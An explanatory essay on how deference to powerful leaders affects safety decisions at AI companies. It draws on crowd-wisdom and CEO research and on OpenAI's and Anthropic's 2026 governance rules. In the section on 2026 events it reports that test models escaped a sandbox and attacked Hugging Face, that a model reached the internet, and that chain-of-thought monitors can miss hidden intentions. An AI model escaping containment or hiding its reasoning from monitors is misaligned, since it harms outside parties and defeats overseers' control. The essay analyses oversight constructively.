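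Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 people factual questions with numerical answers and let them revise their estimates over several rounds. Some participants saw no one else's estimates, some saw the average, and some saw every estimate. Seeing other people's estimates made the group's estimates more alike but not more accurate. Participants also became more confident as their estimates converged.

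More agreement combined with more confidence could be dangerous in a safety review. Suppose eight employees privately estimate the chance that a new model could help someone carry out a serious attack. They answer 4%, 8%, 10%, 12%, 12%, 14%, 16% and 20%, an average of 12%. The company holds back any model if the chance is above 10%, and five of the eight estimates are over that limit. The founder then says she would put it at 2%, and everyone moves halfway toward her. The average falls to 7%, and only one person is still above the limit. The range also halves, from 16 percentage points to 8, so the group looks much surer than before, although its only new information is the founder's opinion.

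The founder's opinion may be worth having. *A normative theory of luck* says people give up private beliefs either because they think others have better information or because they feel uncomfortable going against the crowd. If the true chance of harm is 2% and the founder knows why, people who defer to her better information avoid holding back a safe model. But discomfort with disagreeing would have moved the group just as far if she had been wrong.

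Lorenz's finding is disputed. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) calls it surprising because earlier research by Rowe, Wright and McColl had found that people became more accurate after learning about the group's previous answers. Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola offered a way to reconcile such results in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017). They had more than 1,300 people make numerical estimates online and then revise them. In some groups, each person saw the answers of the same number of neighbors, while in others everyone could see the answers of one central person.

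The groups without a central member became more accurate, even though their members' answers became more alike. The centralized groups were more likely to become less accurate, because members moved their answers toward those of the central person, who was often no more accurate than the rest. This suggests that influence is harmful mainly when too much of it comes from one person.

A likely reason the decentralized groups improved is that people with good answers tend to change them less, so their views gradually count for more. *How Social Influence Affects the Wisdom of Crowds in Influence Networks* (2022) proves more generally that influence improves a group's estimate when the more accurate members have more sway, and makes it worse when they have less. In a centralized group, the result depends on who is at the center, which *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) calls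 "the wisdom of the few". For an AI company, the important question is therefore whether the chief executive is more accurate than the staff on the particular risk they are discussing. A chief executive who correctly predicted how fast AI would improve may know much less about viruses.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) found that the effect of centralization also depends on how people's first guesses are spread out. Their paper, *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four sets of experiments with 2,885 people in total. If almost everyone starts out far too low, for example, the crowd is less accurate to begin with, so a dominant person can do less damage to its accuracy.

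### Three signatures and one opinion

Companies often require several people to approve a decision so that one person's mistake doesn't become the whole company's. People sometimes approve bad projects and reject good ones, and Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied how an organization's structure affects how often it makes each mistake.

Suppose three reviewers examine every proposed release of an AI model. Each approves an unsafe release with probability 0.2 and a safe one with probability 0.9. If all three must approve and they judge independently, an unsafe release is approved with probability 0.2³, or 0.008, and a safe one with probability 0.9³, or 0.729.

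Now suppose one of the three is the founder. On half of the releases the other two judge for themselves, and on the other half both copy her. An unsafe release now gets through with probability

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 0.104

This is 13 times the earlier figure, although the rules have not changed. Each reviewer still holds a decision right, and the minutes still record three approvals.

| Rule | Unsafe releases approved | Safe releases approved |
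|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20% | 90% |
| All three must approve, and judge independently | 0.8% | 73% |
| All three must approve, but two copy the founder half the time | 10.4% | 81% |
| Two of three must approve, and judge independently | 10.4% | 97% |

The last two rows show that a simple majority of independent reviewers lets through exactly as many unsafe releases as the three-signature rule with copying, but approves far more of the safe ones. The company whose reviewers copy refuses about a fifth of its safe releases, and it could have had the same protection while refusing far fewer.

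Each extra veto blocks some good releases, even when every reviewer is independent. In this example, each additional reviewer refuses a tenth of the remaining good releases, so requiring five approvals would let only 59% of them through. A refused release might have helped programmers find security flaws or doctors read scans. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) analyzes this trade-off and also accounts for the time people spend reviewing.

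Whether copying does more harm than good depends on how harmful an unsafe release is. Suppose a company considers 1,000 releases, of which 100 are unsafe. With independent reviewers, it approves about one unsafe release and refuses 244 safe ones. With copying, it approves about ten unsafe releases and refuses 167 safe ones. Copying therefore lets through about 77 more safe releases and just under ten more unsafe ones. This does more good than harm only if the harm from an unsafe release is less than about eight times the benefit of a safe one. That might well be true for a photo-editing app, but it is very unlikely for a model that can help someone make a biological weapon.

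Having several AI companies makes the problem worse. Sah and Stiglitz contrast a hierarchy, where a project needs approval at every level, with a polyarchy, where any one of several decision makers can approve it alone. A careful company is meant to be a hierarchy, but the industry is a polyarchy. If three companies independently consider releasing the same dangerous capability, and each has a 0.8% chance of wrongly approving it, the chance that at least one does is 2.4%. If each has a 10.4% chance, that rises to 28%.

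Copying is an extreme form of correlated judgment. People can also lean the same way without copying, and a standard formula shows how much this reduces the value of a large group. If each of n judges has an error with variance v, and the errors of any two judges have correlation r, the variance of their average error is

(v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average of m independent judges would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

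m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine judges with a correlation of r = 0.5 are equivalent to 9/5, or 1.8, independent judges. Adding more judges hardly helps, because at this correlation even an unlimited number would never be equivalent to more than two.

A correlation of 0.5 can easily arise. If nine people start with independent estimates and all move halfway toward the estimate of a leader who is about as accurate as they are, the errors of any two of them will have a correlation of 0.5. Each person's estimate improves because it now combines two opinions, so together the nine are worth about 3.6 of the original estimates. That is more than the 1.8 they would be worth at the same correlation without the improvement, but well short of nine.

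*Fallibility in human organizations* (Sah, 1991) cites a theorem by Moore and Shannon showing that a reliable system can be built from unreliable parts if there are enough of them, though perfect reliability would require infinitely many. The theorem also assumes that the parts fail independently, and deference undermines that assumption.

### Powerful chief executives and variable results

If the results of experiments with students apply to real leaders, powerful and widely praised chief executives should make some mistakes out of unusual confidence. Mathew Hayward and Donald Hambrick looked for such mistakes in *Explaining the Premiums Paid for Large Acquisitions* (1997). A company usually pays more than the market price to buy another, and the buyer's chief executive has to believe she can make the purchase worth the extra money.

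Hayward and Hambrick studied 106 large acquisitions, using three indirect signs of hubris, or exaggerated self-confidence, in the buyer's chief executive: the company's recent success, recent press praise for the chief executive, and how much more the chief executive earned than the next-highest-paid executive. Buyers whose chief executives showed more of these signs paid higher premiums, especially where the board was less able to object. Those buyers' shareholders also lost more afterward, which makes it harder to argue that the press had identified the best dealmakers.

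In *It's All about Me* (2007), Arijit Chatterjee and Hambrick used similar methods to study narcissism in 111 chief executives of computer hardware and software companies. Few chief executives would sit for a personality test, so they measured things like the size of the executive's photograph in the annual report and how often he said "I" in interviews. The more narcissistic executives made more and larger acquisitions and changed strategy more. Their companies' results were more extreme and fluctuated more, but on average were no better or worse than those of other companies.

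*Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (2005), by Renée Adams, Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira, similarly found that large American companies with powerful chief executives had more variable results in the 1990s, and were among both the best and the worst performers. The economists counted a chief executive as more powerful if he had founded the company, also held the titles of chair and president, or was the only executive on the board.

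When several people have to agree on a decision, they usually compromise, and one person's extreme opinion rarely prevails. But if one person decides, her best and worst ideas both go through. Similarly, Sah and Stiglitz show in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (1986) that the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is centralized. A very capable leader does a lot of good in such a system by choosing capable people.

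Some of the correlation may have other causes. Founders tend to run younger companies in fast-changing industries, where results would vary a lot under anyone. Even so, these findings contradict the simple claim that powerful leaders are bad for companies. They also mean that a powerful chief executive could be unusually cautious and stop a release that a committee would have approved.

Variable results are often fine for investors. If someone owns shares in 300 companies, gains on the best can offset losses on the worst. Variable results can even be good for a company, if it can try ten bold ideas, drop the eight that fail and expand the two that work. Both strategies depend on the investor or company surviving the failures.

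Suppose two companies make decisions worth 10 units on average. The results follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 5 at the first company and 10 at the second. Any result below −15 is an irreversible disaster. The first company would cause about one disaster per 3.5 million decisions and the second about one per 160, even though their average decisions are equally good. Real results don't follow a bell curve this neatly, but when the worst outcomes are permanent, the average can leave out most of what matters.

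A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers if it notices a problem in time, but it can't take back a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) after publishing them, because anyone may have copied them. The case against letting one person decide is therefore much stronger for publishing weights than for a trial with a few hundred customers.

### How much of this applies to AI companies?

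Chief executives of AI companies have the titles that made people defer in the murder mystery. There is also some evidence that people at these companies keep concerns from a leader, as Ilya Sutskever did when he kept his memo from Sam Altman. But the memo accused Altman of dishonesty, which he denies. An engineer with a puzzling test result has much less reason to hide it and may even win praise for finding it.

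The letter demanding Altman's return is better evidence that public agreement can mislead. Sutskever and Mira Murati both signed it after working on the case against him, so a unanimous vote in a safety review might also hide serious doubts. However, few safety reviews threaten everyone's job and savings, as Altman's firing did.

Outsiders can mostly only guess how much these leaders listen. To measure it, they would need to know what a chief executive thought before getting advice, what the advice was, and what he thought afterward, and companies have little reason to publish that. The figure of half in the copying example is also invented, because the data isn't public. The true figure might be 5% at one company and 90% at another, and it probably varies with the subject, since a biologist has more reason to trust her own judgment on viruses than on the company's finances.

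Deference at an AI company is sometimes deserved, which may be the biggest difference from the experiments. See and her colleagues made randomly chosen people feel powerful, so the feeling had nothing to do with skill. Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei spent years in AI research before they ran large companies, and an employee may be right to give their opinions extra weight. The employee has less reason to defer on whether an inconclusive test is a warning when the leader's reputation comes from raising money or building popular products.

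Reviewers would not be independent even if the leader left the room. They would still have read the same test results and learned from many of the same colleagues, and they may own shares that would rise if the launch went well. These shared influences can raise the correlation between their judgments even without a charismatic leader. If nine reviewers have a correlation of 0.3 before the leader speaks, they count as only about 2.6 independent judges.

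## Who decides to train, pause or release a model

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the written rules leave most decisions about a model to the chief executive. Staff advise him beforehand, directors can question him afterward, and at Anthropic one colleague must decide with him. In 2026 OpenAI stopped some of its most important training more than once, and Anthropic announced that it had reached one of its danger thresholds. It is less clear how much of this the rules required.

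### A model's path through OpenAI

OpenAI has two overlapping sets of rules. The Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, is the company's own system for managing the most serious risks, and OpenAI (2026) describes it as the foundation of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how OpenAI complies with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice.

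Suppose OpenAI has nearly finished a model that is very good at finding security flaws. Testers first run automated evaluations and compare the results with preset scores that suggest a model may have reached a new tier of risk. If the model reaches those scores, they look for more evidence, for example by asking experts to try to misuse it. Someone then has to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold for that tier, a decision OpenAI calls "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

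Leaving room for judgment makes sense because a test can understate a model's abilities. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it finds seven of ten planted flaws, and it finds six but runs out of time on two of the others. A fixed rule would classify it as not dangerous, while a sensible tester would want to rerun the test. But if the model finds eight, a chief executive who wants to launch can use the same room for judgment to argue that the planted flaws were unrealistically easy. He may be right, but an outsider who sees only the final decision can't tell.

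Two of OpenAI's practices push its judgment toward caution. It treats the result of a single test as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it has treated some models as over a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. OpenAI says it has done the latter "out of an abundance of caution", which doesn't commit it to doing so again.

The *Frontier Governance Framework*'s section on who is responsible for managing risk mostly divides legal duties between two subsidiaries. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the Californian law, and the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversee risk for European purposes. OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for the chain of approval. In the April 2025 edition, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff, reviews the evidence and makes a non-binding recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates,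 then makes the final decision, including whether to accept any risk that the safeguards don't remove.

The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee is above him. Under terms that the attorneys general of Delaware and California accepted in October 2025, it can require extra safeguards and can halt a release even when the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. This is a strong decision right because the committee doesn't have to prove that anyone broke a rule. Its chair, Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press the following month that it could ask for a release to be delayed until certain safeguards were ready. He declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential.

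The committee's power to halt a release is clearer than its power to halt training. Both powers depend on the committee finding out in time, and most of what it knows about a model comes from people who work for the chief executive. But a chief executive who knows the committee can say no has a reason to prepare a better case. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a committee that never blocks anything is doing its job or approving whatever it gets.

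### Two signatures at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the decision to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer puts the policy into practice, approves relevant decisions about training and deployment, and settles questions about what the policy means. In October 2024, Anthropic gave that post to Jared Kaplan, who, like Amodei, is a co-founder of the company. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

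The main document that Amodei and the officer approve is a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Staff experts assess the company's models and write a draft, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. Amodei and the officer then receive the draft and the criticism and make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is good enough and on any resulting plans for training or deployment. They share the decision, the report and the internal criticism with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterward.

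Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each new model, so it makes many decisions between reports. If it lets its own staff use a new model and concludes that the model poses much greater risks than earlier ones, it has to publish an analysis within 30 days of that conclusion. The next Risk Report has to explain how the company made the decision and whether it still looks reasonable. These duties are useful, but they apply after somebody has made the decision.

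When the case for continuing depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Trust have to approve the report before Anthropic can go ahead. Marginal risk is the extra danger that Anthropic adds to a world where other companies are building similar models anyway. In an invented example, Anthropic might believe that the industry has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that the chance would be 4.8% if Anthropic stopped. The total danger would be terrible, but Anthropic could argue that its own share was small and that staying in business allowed it to do useful safety research. Almost any company could make this argument at almost any time, so requiring a second opinion is sensible.

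*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes the approval rule as applying when a decision rests partly on marginal risk. Anthropic's own wording is narrower and requires marginal risk to play a "major role". The policy doesn't specify who decides whether the role is major, but the Responsible Scaling Officer has general authority to interpret the policy. The two people who would lose sole control of the decision may therefore decide whether the rule applies. They would still have to send the report to the directors, who could object if they thought the two had avoided the rule and, as a last resort, replace the chief executive.

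The policy also has no rule for disagreements between Amodei and the officer. Both have to approve, so either should be able to stop a model by refusing. It is less clear that an officer could hold out for long against a chief executive who may be able to replace him.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises? | Safety Advisory Group, sometimes with outside experts | Staff experts and usually trusted outsiders |
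| Who decides? | The chief executive or someone he designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who can overrule them? | The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, and the board can reverse a decision | The board and the Trust must approve if marginal risk plays a major role; otherwise they learn of the decision afterward |
| Who can stop a training run in an emergency? | Safety, security and research teams, after an alert they can't resolve | No specific rule |
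| Who can change the rules? | Legal staff run the process, and the committee sees major changes | The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust |
| What if the chief executive is absent? | Someone he has designated can decide | No specific rule |

The last row matters most in an emergency. A planned launch can wait a day, so it doesn't require a designated deputy. But a company that discovers a model is dangerous while its chief executive is in surgery needs to know who can act. At Anthropic, the remaining officer could presumably refuse to approve anything, which is the safe response to a proposed release. It is less clear who could approve an urgent exception or settle a dispute about restarting work.

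### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The frameworks that the other large American developers published in 2025 were generally less specific about which person decides. Google DeepMind required an "appropriate corporate governance body" to accept the safety argument for a model with dangerous capabilities before general release, and named several internal councils as examples. Meta gave the decision to a leadership team, which could approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. xAI planned to make individual "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers, such as cyberattacks. Later versions may assign these responsibilities differently.

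A group decision at Google can limit Demis Hassabis because his superiors can support the group against him. At Meta and at SpaceX, which owns xAI, a framework can inform the founder and perhaps embarrass him, but it would be hard to use it to stop him because he controls the votes.

### Who can rewrite the rules

A decision right restrains a leader less if that leader can change it. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of several departments and executive leadership can all propose changes to the framework, and the legal department decides which updates it needs. The department presents major updates to the Safety and Security Committee and to the directors of the Irish subsidiary "for oversight", but the framework doesn't explicitly give the committee a vote on amendments. OpenAI publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days.

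Anthropic's procedure is stricter. Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change to the policy, and the board has to approve it in consultation with the Trust. Anthropic still published a complete rewrite of the policy in February 2026 and four revisions between April and July.

The rewrite weakened Anthropic's commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Tests often left its models in a "zone of ambiguity", where it could not show whether a risk was low or high. Governments had moved slowly. And some of the protections it would eventually need, such as security against the best-equipped national intelligence services, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

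Anthropic also argued that if a careful company stops alone, the least careful ones may set the pace. This argument is serious and might be right, but a company that simply wanted to keep going would say the same thing, so it matters who had to agree. The directors had to approve, but the Trust's formal role under the policy was to be consulted.

Other revisions strengthened oversight. According to Anthropic, the Trust gained the power in April to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. A smaller change from May 2025 is harder to classify. Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, and put it into force the same month. Anthropic explained that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of people misusing a model, which they could do without stealing it. That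 may be correct, but the timing shows that a company can meet a standard partly by changing it.

### From Hugging Face to the first pause

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to contain them, and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the other jobs one at a time.

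The incident exposed a weakness in rules designed mainly around release. The models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased, and a committee that can halt a release can do little about harm that happens during a test. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had concentrated on what it considered the riskiest work and hadn't covered every training run in which a model used tools.

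A second problem followed within weeks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only the goal. Astra had not been involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

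OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal evaluations and expert opinion. It published no scores. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. This is the best example from 2026 of a written rule working as intended, because the company had decided years earlier what it would do if a model became this dangerous and then did much of it.

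OpenAI went further on 18 August, when it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and the company wanted more evidence from smaller runs before starting it. It said the new security work had caused great cost and delay to its research.

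Neither August announcement names the person who decided. Both are credited to OpenAI and use "we" throughout. Under the Preparedness Framework, Sam Altman or someone he designated would normally have made the final decision on Astra, but the pause may not have been Altman's idea. The safety staff may have insisted on it, or the engineers may have said that the systems weren't secure enough to use, leaving him little to decide.

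OpenAI explained its concerns, but to judge whether the pause went beyond the minimum, outsiders would need the test results, the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and a record of who disagreed. Two weeks might be a real sacrifice while companies are racing each other, or it might be about as long as the engineers needed to repair the sandboxes.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. It has since released the model with stronger safeguards. The Safety and Security Committee's power is most useful for decisions like this, because releasing a model can be a mistake even when it has every safeguard the company requires.

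### Stopping without asking the chief executive

The August changes also gave some power to people well below Altman. OpenAI now aims to send an alert within 30 minutes when its monitoring system picks up worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

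When nobody is sure whether a model is dangerous, the ordinary approval process leaves the decision to a chief executive, who can decide that the risk is acceptable. Under the alert rule, the run stops if the engineer on duty can't show that the model isn't dangerous. She doesn't have to convince Altman that it is, or even believe so herself.

But a model could keep working for up to an hour while people wait for the alert and then investigate it, which is a long time for software. The monitors also rely partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that this reasoning doesn't always reflect what a model is doing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company knew of the problem and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in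 that reasoning. If the monitors still miss a problem, the rule that stops a run after an alert won't take effect.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after another failure, in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes the changes it made. The company now trains frontier models without a live internet connection, and it requires one review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. A central system can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

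The most automatic of the new safeguards stops a training job without anyone's order if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In July somebody had to decide on a shutdown, but by November it could happen automatically for at least one kind of failure, which is close to what Weber meant by routinization.

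OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that developers be required to write down their safety argument before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. This requirement would help anyone who wants to check a decision later, because a chief executive who overrode the argument would have to do so in writing. It wouldn't change who makes the decision unless OpenAI also gave somebody else the right to reject the case.

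Automatic stops are much easier to write than automatic restarts, because a monitor can detect an internet connection but not whether a company understands its model well enough to begin again. Each pause in 2026 therefore ended when a company judged that the safeguards had become good enough, and that company was losing time for as long as the pause lasted.

### How Anthropic met its own threshold

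Anthropic faced a different kind of decision in the autumn. Its policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, which could make every other danger arrive sooner. Anthropic would reach this threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress sped up dramatically, probably because AI was doing the research.

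For the second, Anthropic has to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve. Its example starts with a year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold. Together that makes a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, so the gain becomes

9 × 9 = 81

or eighty-one-fold. This is far more demanding than doubling how much each researcher gets done, because a company with twice the effective staff may still have to wait for computers or run out of easy improvements.

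Anthropic changed this definition in April and again in July. Under the July version, the threshold is met only if the overall rate of progress rises, even if AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise have been. For example, if progress would have slowed to half its old speed as the easy ideas ran out, but AI tools brought it back to normal, the tools would have doubled the pace without meeting the threshold. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and a steady trend may just stay steady. That reason is respectable, but the change also shows how much can depend on a definition that Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose.

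In its August Risk Report, Anthropic assessed the models it had on 15 July. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to a private version of the report and a lot of other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that those models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said it was plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold in July. The same day, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that METR had found Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

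Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an earlier version of the prospectus, which warned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" it. In the new version, Anthropic said it based its conclusion on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before, it had concluded in the technical report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

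As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns where research is heading. But the difference could affect whether an outside review is compulsory. The policy requires one when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded crosses this threshold. If the company has crossed it but none of its models has, the review might be optional on a strict reading. It would be strange for Anthropic to rely on that reading, especially as it already lets METR examine its work, but the officer who interprets the policy would have to decide.

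The filing attributes the determination to Anthropic rather than to a person. Under the policy, Amodei and the officer would most likely have made it, and they had a strong commercial reason to delay because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. They may also have had legal reasons not to delay, since a company that hides an important risk from investors can end up in court. METR's review may have influenced them, but the earlier warning in the prospectus suggests that they were already close to the same conclusion.

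### When a threshold leads to a delay

Meeting the threshold didn't commit Anthropic to stop. Its policy requires it to delay training or deployment in two situations. First, if it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it must wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it must match them.

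Both conditions are hard to satisfy because a company rarely has clear evidence about its rivals' secret projects. The most likely case in practice seems to be that several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. That case falls between the two conditions, and Anthropic has promised only that it "would strongly consider pausing" there. It has also said that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is right. This freedom is valuable to a cautious leader, but it does very little to help anyone predict what the company will do under a less cautious one.

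Anthropic also recommends that, once AI can automate research to this extent, every developer should be able to show that even its most trusted insiders couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe. It wants internal controls on employees "up to and including the company’s CEO". Few corporate policies treat the chief executive as a possible source of danger. But Anthropic says it can't promise to follow the recommendation alone, and its chief executive is one of the two people who approve the assessment of how well the company is doing.

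### Asking rivals to slow down too

OpenAI has reached a similar conclusion about the difficulty of acting alone, which helps explain why Altman and Greg Brockman called in late November for shared limits on capability. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the first check would measure how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify the limit or what a company would have to do to pass.

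OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one way to tell how close a model is to a limit. A model with a perplexity of ten is about as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among ten equally likely next words, so a lower number means better prediction. Perplexity is attractive because several companies could calculate it on the same text. But a model that predicts text well isn't necessarily dangerous, and OpenAI wants to use other tests too. The companies would still have to weigh different kinds of evidence, and someone would have to settle their disagreements.

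Altman and Brockman cited the autumn's pause in their case, describing it as a decision that put their company at a competitive disadvantage. This doesn't prove that either of them ordered the pause, but they did publicly endorse it. The pause also gives them a reason to want rules for everyone, since a company that has accepted a disadvantage for the sake of caution would like its rivals to accept it too.

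Leaders with great personal authority may be especially good at reaching this kind of agreement, because each can probably get his own company to comply and the others know it. Axios reported in August that all the frontier companies had signed a letter on "pacing" AI development. In the same report, Anthropic said that its safeguards already prevented the behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's, and neither company was stopping work altogether. Companies can easily sign such a letter when each can decide for itself whether it is time to slow down.

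### Whose caution was it?

On a favorable reading, leaders used their standing in 2026 to be careful. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and put its largest run on hold while racing Anthropic and Google, and both steps went beyond the restrictions on Astra. A weak chief executive might have struggled to explain that to investors. Some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings about AI, according to a report by The Information cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), though another investor told Axios that the warnings were credible. A founder whom investors can't easily remove can ignore such complaints.

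On an unfavorable reading, the companies were only as careful as their leaders wanted to be. No outsider could have forced OpenAI to hold back its largest training run, and OpenAI can start the run when it decides it has enough evidence. Anthropic gave up its firmest promise in February. Both companies can interpret their own thresholds and have a great deal of money at stake in how they interpret them.

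Neither reading explains everything that happened. The restrictions on Astra are the best evidence for the power of rules, because OpenAI had committed to the rule long before it knew which model would be affected or how much money it would lose. But someone first had to accept that a few days of tests were enough to invoke the rule. A leader who wanted to avoid it could have asked for another month of testing and sounded reasonable.

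Suppose a company's current chief executive would stop nine out of ten dangerous projects, his successor would stop four out of ten, and a rule would stop seven out of ten regardless of who is in charge. If the rule and the leader miss projects independently of each other, adding the rule raises the share of dangerous projects stopped from 90% to 97% under the careful current leader and from 40% to 82% under his careless successor. These are gains of 7 and 42 percentage points.

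This is a good reason for a careful leader to write strict rules even if he thinks he doesn't need them, but it depends on the next leader being unable to get around them. If a successor can redefine the threshold, choose a friendly deputy or decide that the evidence is too weak to count, the 82% falls back toward 40%. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee's power is the least exposed to this, since the chief executive can't simply reinterpret it. At Anthropic, the least exposed power is the board's vote on changes to the policy, combined with the Trust's power to choose most of the directors. The automatic shutdown will work under any chief executive until someone with the authority to switch it off does so because it is getting in the way.

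## What happens when a leader leaves

The people who wrote the safety rules at OpenAI and Anthropic will eventually hand them to someone else. How much changes will depend on how much the departing leader mattered. Ordinary departures are poor evidence of a leader's influence, because leaders often leave when something has already gone wrong. The best evidence comes from leaders who died or fell ill without warning. The most prominent recent case is much harder to interpret, because Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia during a scandal on 12 November 2026 and had his job back 11 days later.

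### Why researchers study deaths

Suppose a company makes a profit of $100 million in a typical year, but luck can move that by $40 million either way. After a year of bad luck cuts profit to $60 million, the board fires the chief executive. Profit will probably return to about $100 million the next year whoever is in charge, so the new chief executive will look $40 million better than the old one. Luck can also flatter a founder who retires after the best year in the company's history, because almost anyone who follows her will look worse.

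National politics has the same problem. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* notes that coups are less likely when growth is good and that American presidents are less likely to win re-election in a recession. Growth affects who leads, so simply comparing growth before and after a change of leader can't separate this effect from the leader's effect on growth.

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of such deaths doesn't depend on the state of the economy. They collected data on 1,108 leaders in 130 countries from 1945 to 2000, of whom 105 died in office. They excluded 28 assassinations, since a country's troubles may provoke an assassin, and some other deaths for which the data were inadequate, which left 57. For each one, they compared economic growth in the five years before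 the death with growth in the five years after it. They left out the year of the death because the transition might disrupt the economy temporarily.

Growth fluctuates under any leader, so they had to test whether it changed more around these deaths than chance would explain. Let σ be the typical yearly fluctuation and T the number of years on each side. Chance alone gives the change in average growth a variance of 2σ²/T. Jones and Olken divided each squared change by that amount and averaged the results to get a number, J, which should be close to 1 if leaders make no difference. It was 1.312. If successive leaders are no more alike than any other two, the effect of leader quality is

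θ = σ × √((J − 1) / T)

With σ at about 6 percentage points and T at 5, θ is about 1.5. A leader one standard deviation better than average therefore adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth every year, which after a decade would make a country about 16% richer than it would be under an average leader.

The average change in economic growth after a leader's death was almost exactly zero. Some countries did much better and others did worse. Mozambique's economy, for example, shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash. So the deaths show that it matters who leads, but not that a country should expect to suffer when its leader dies.

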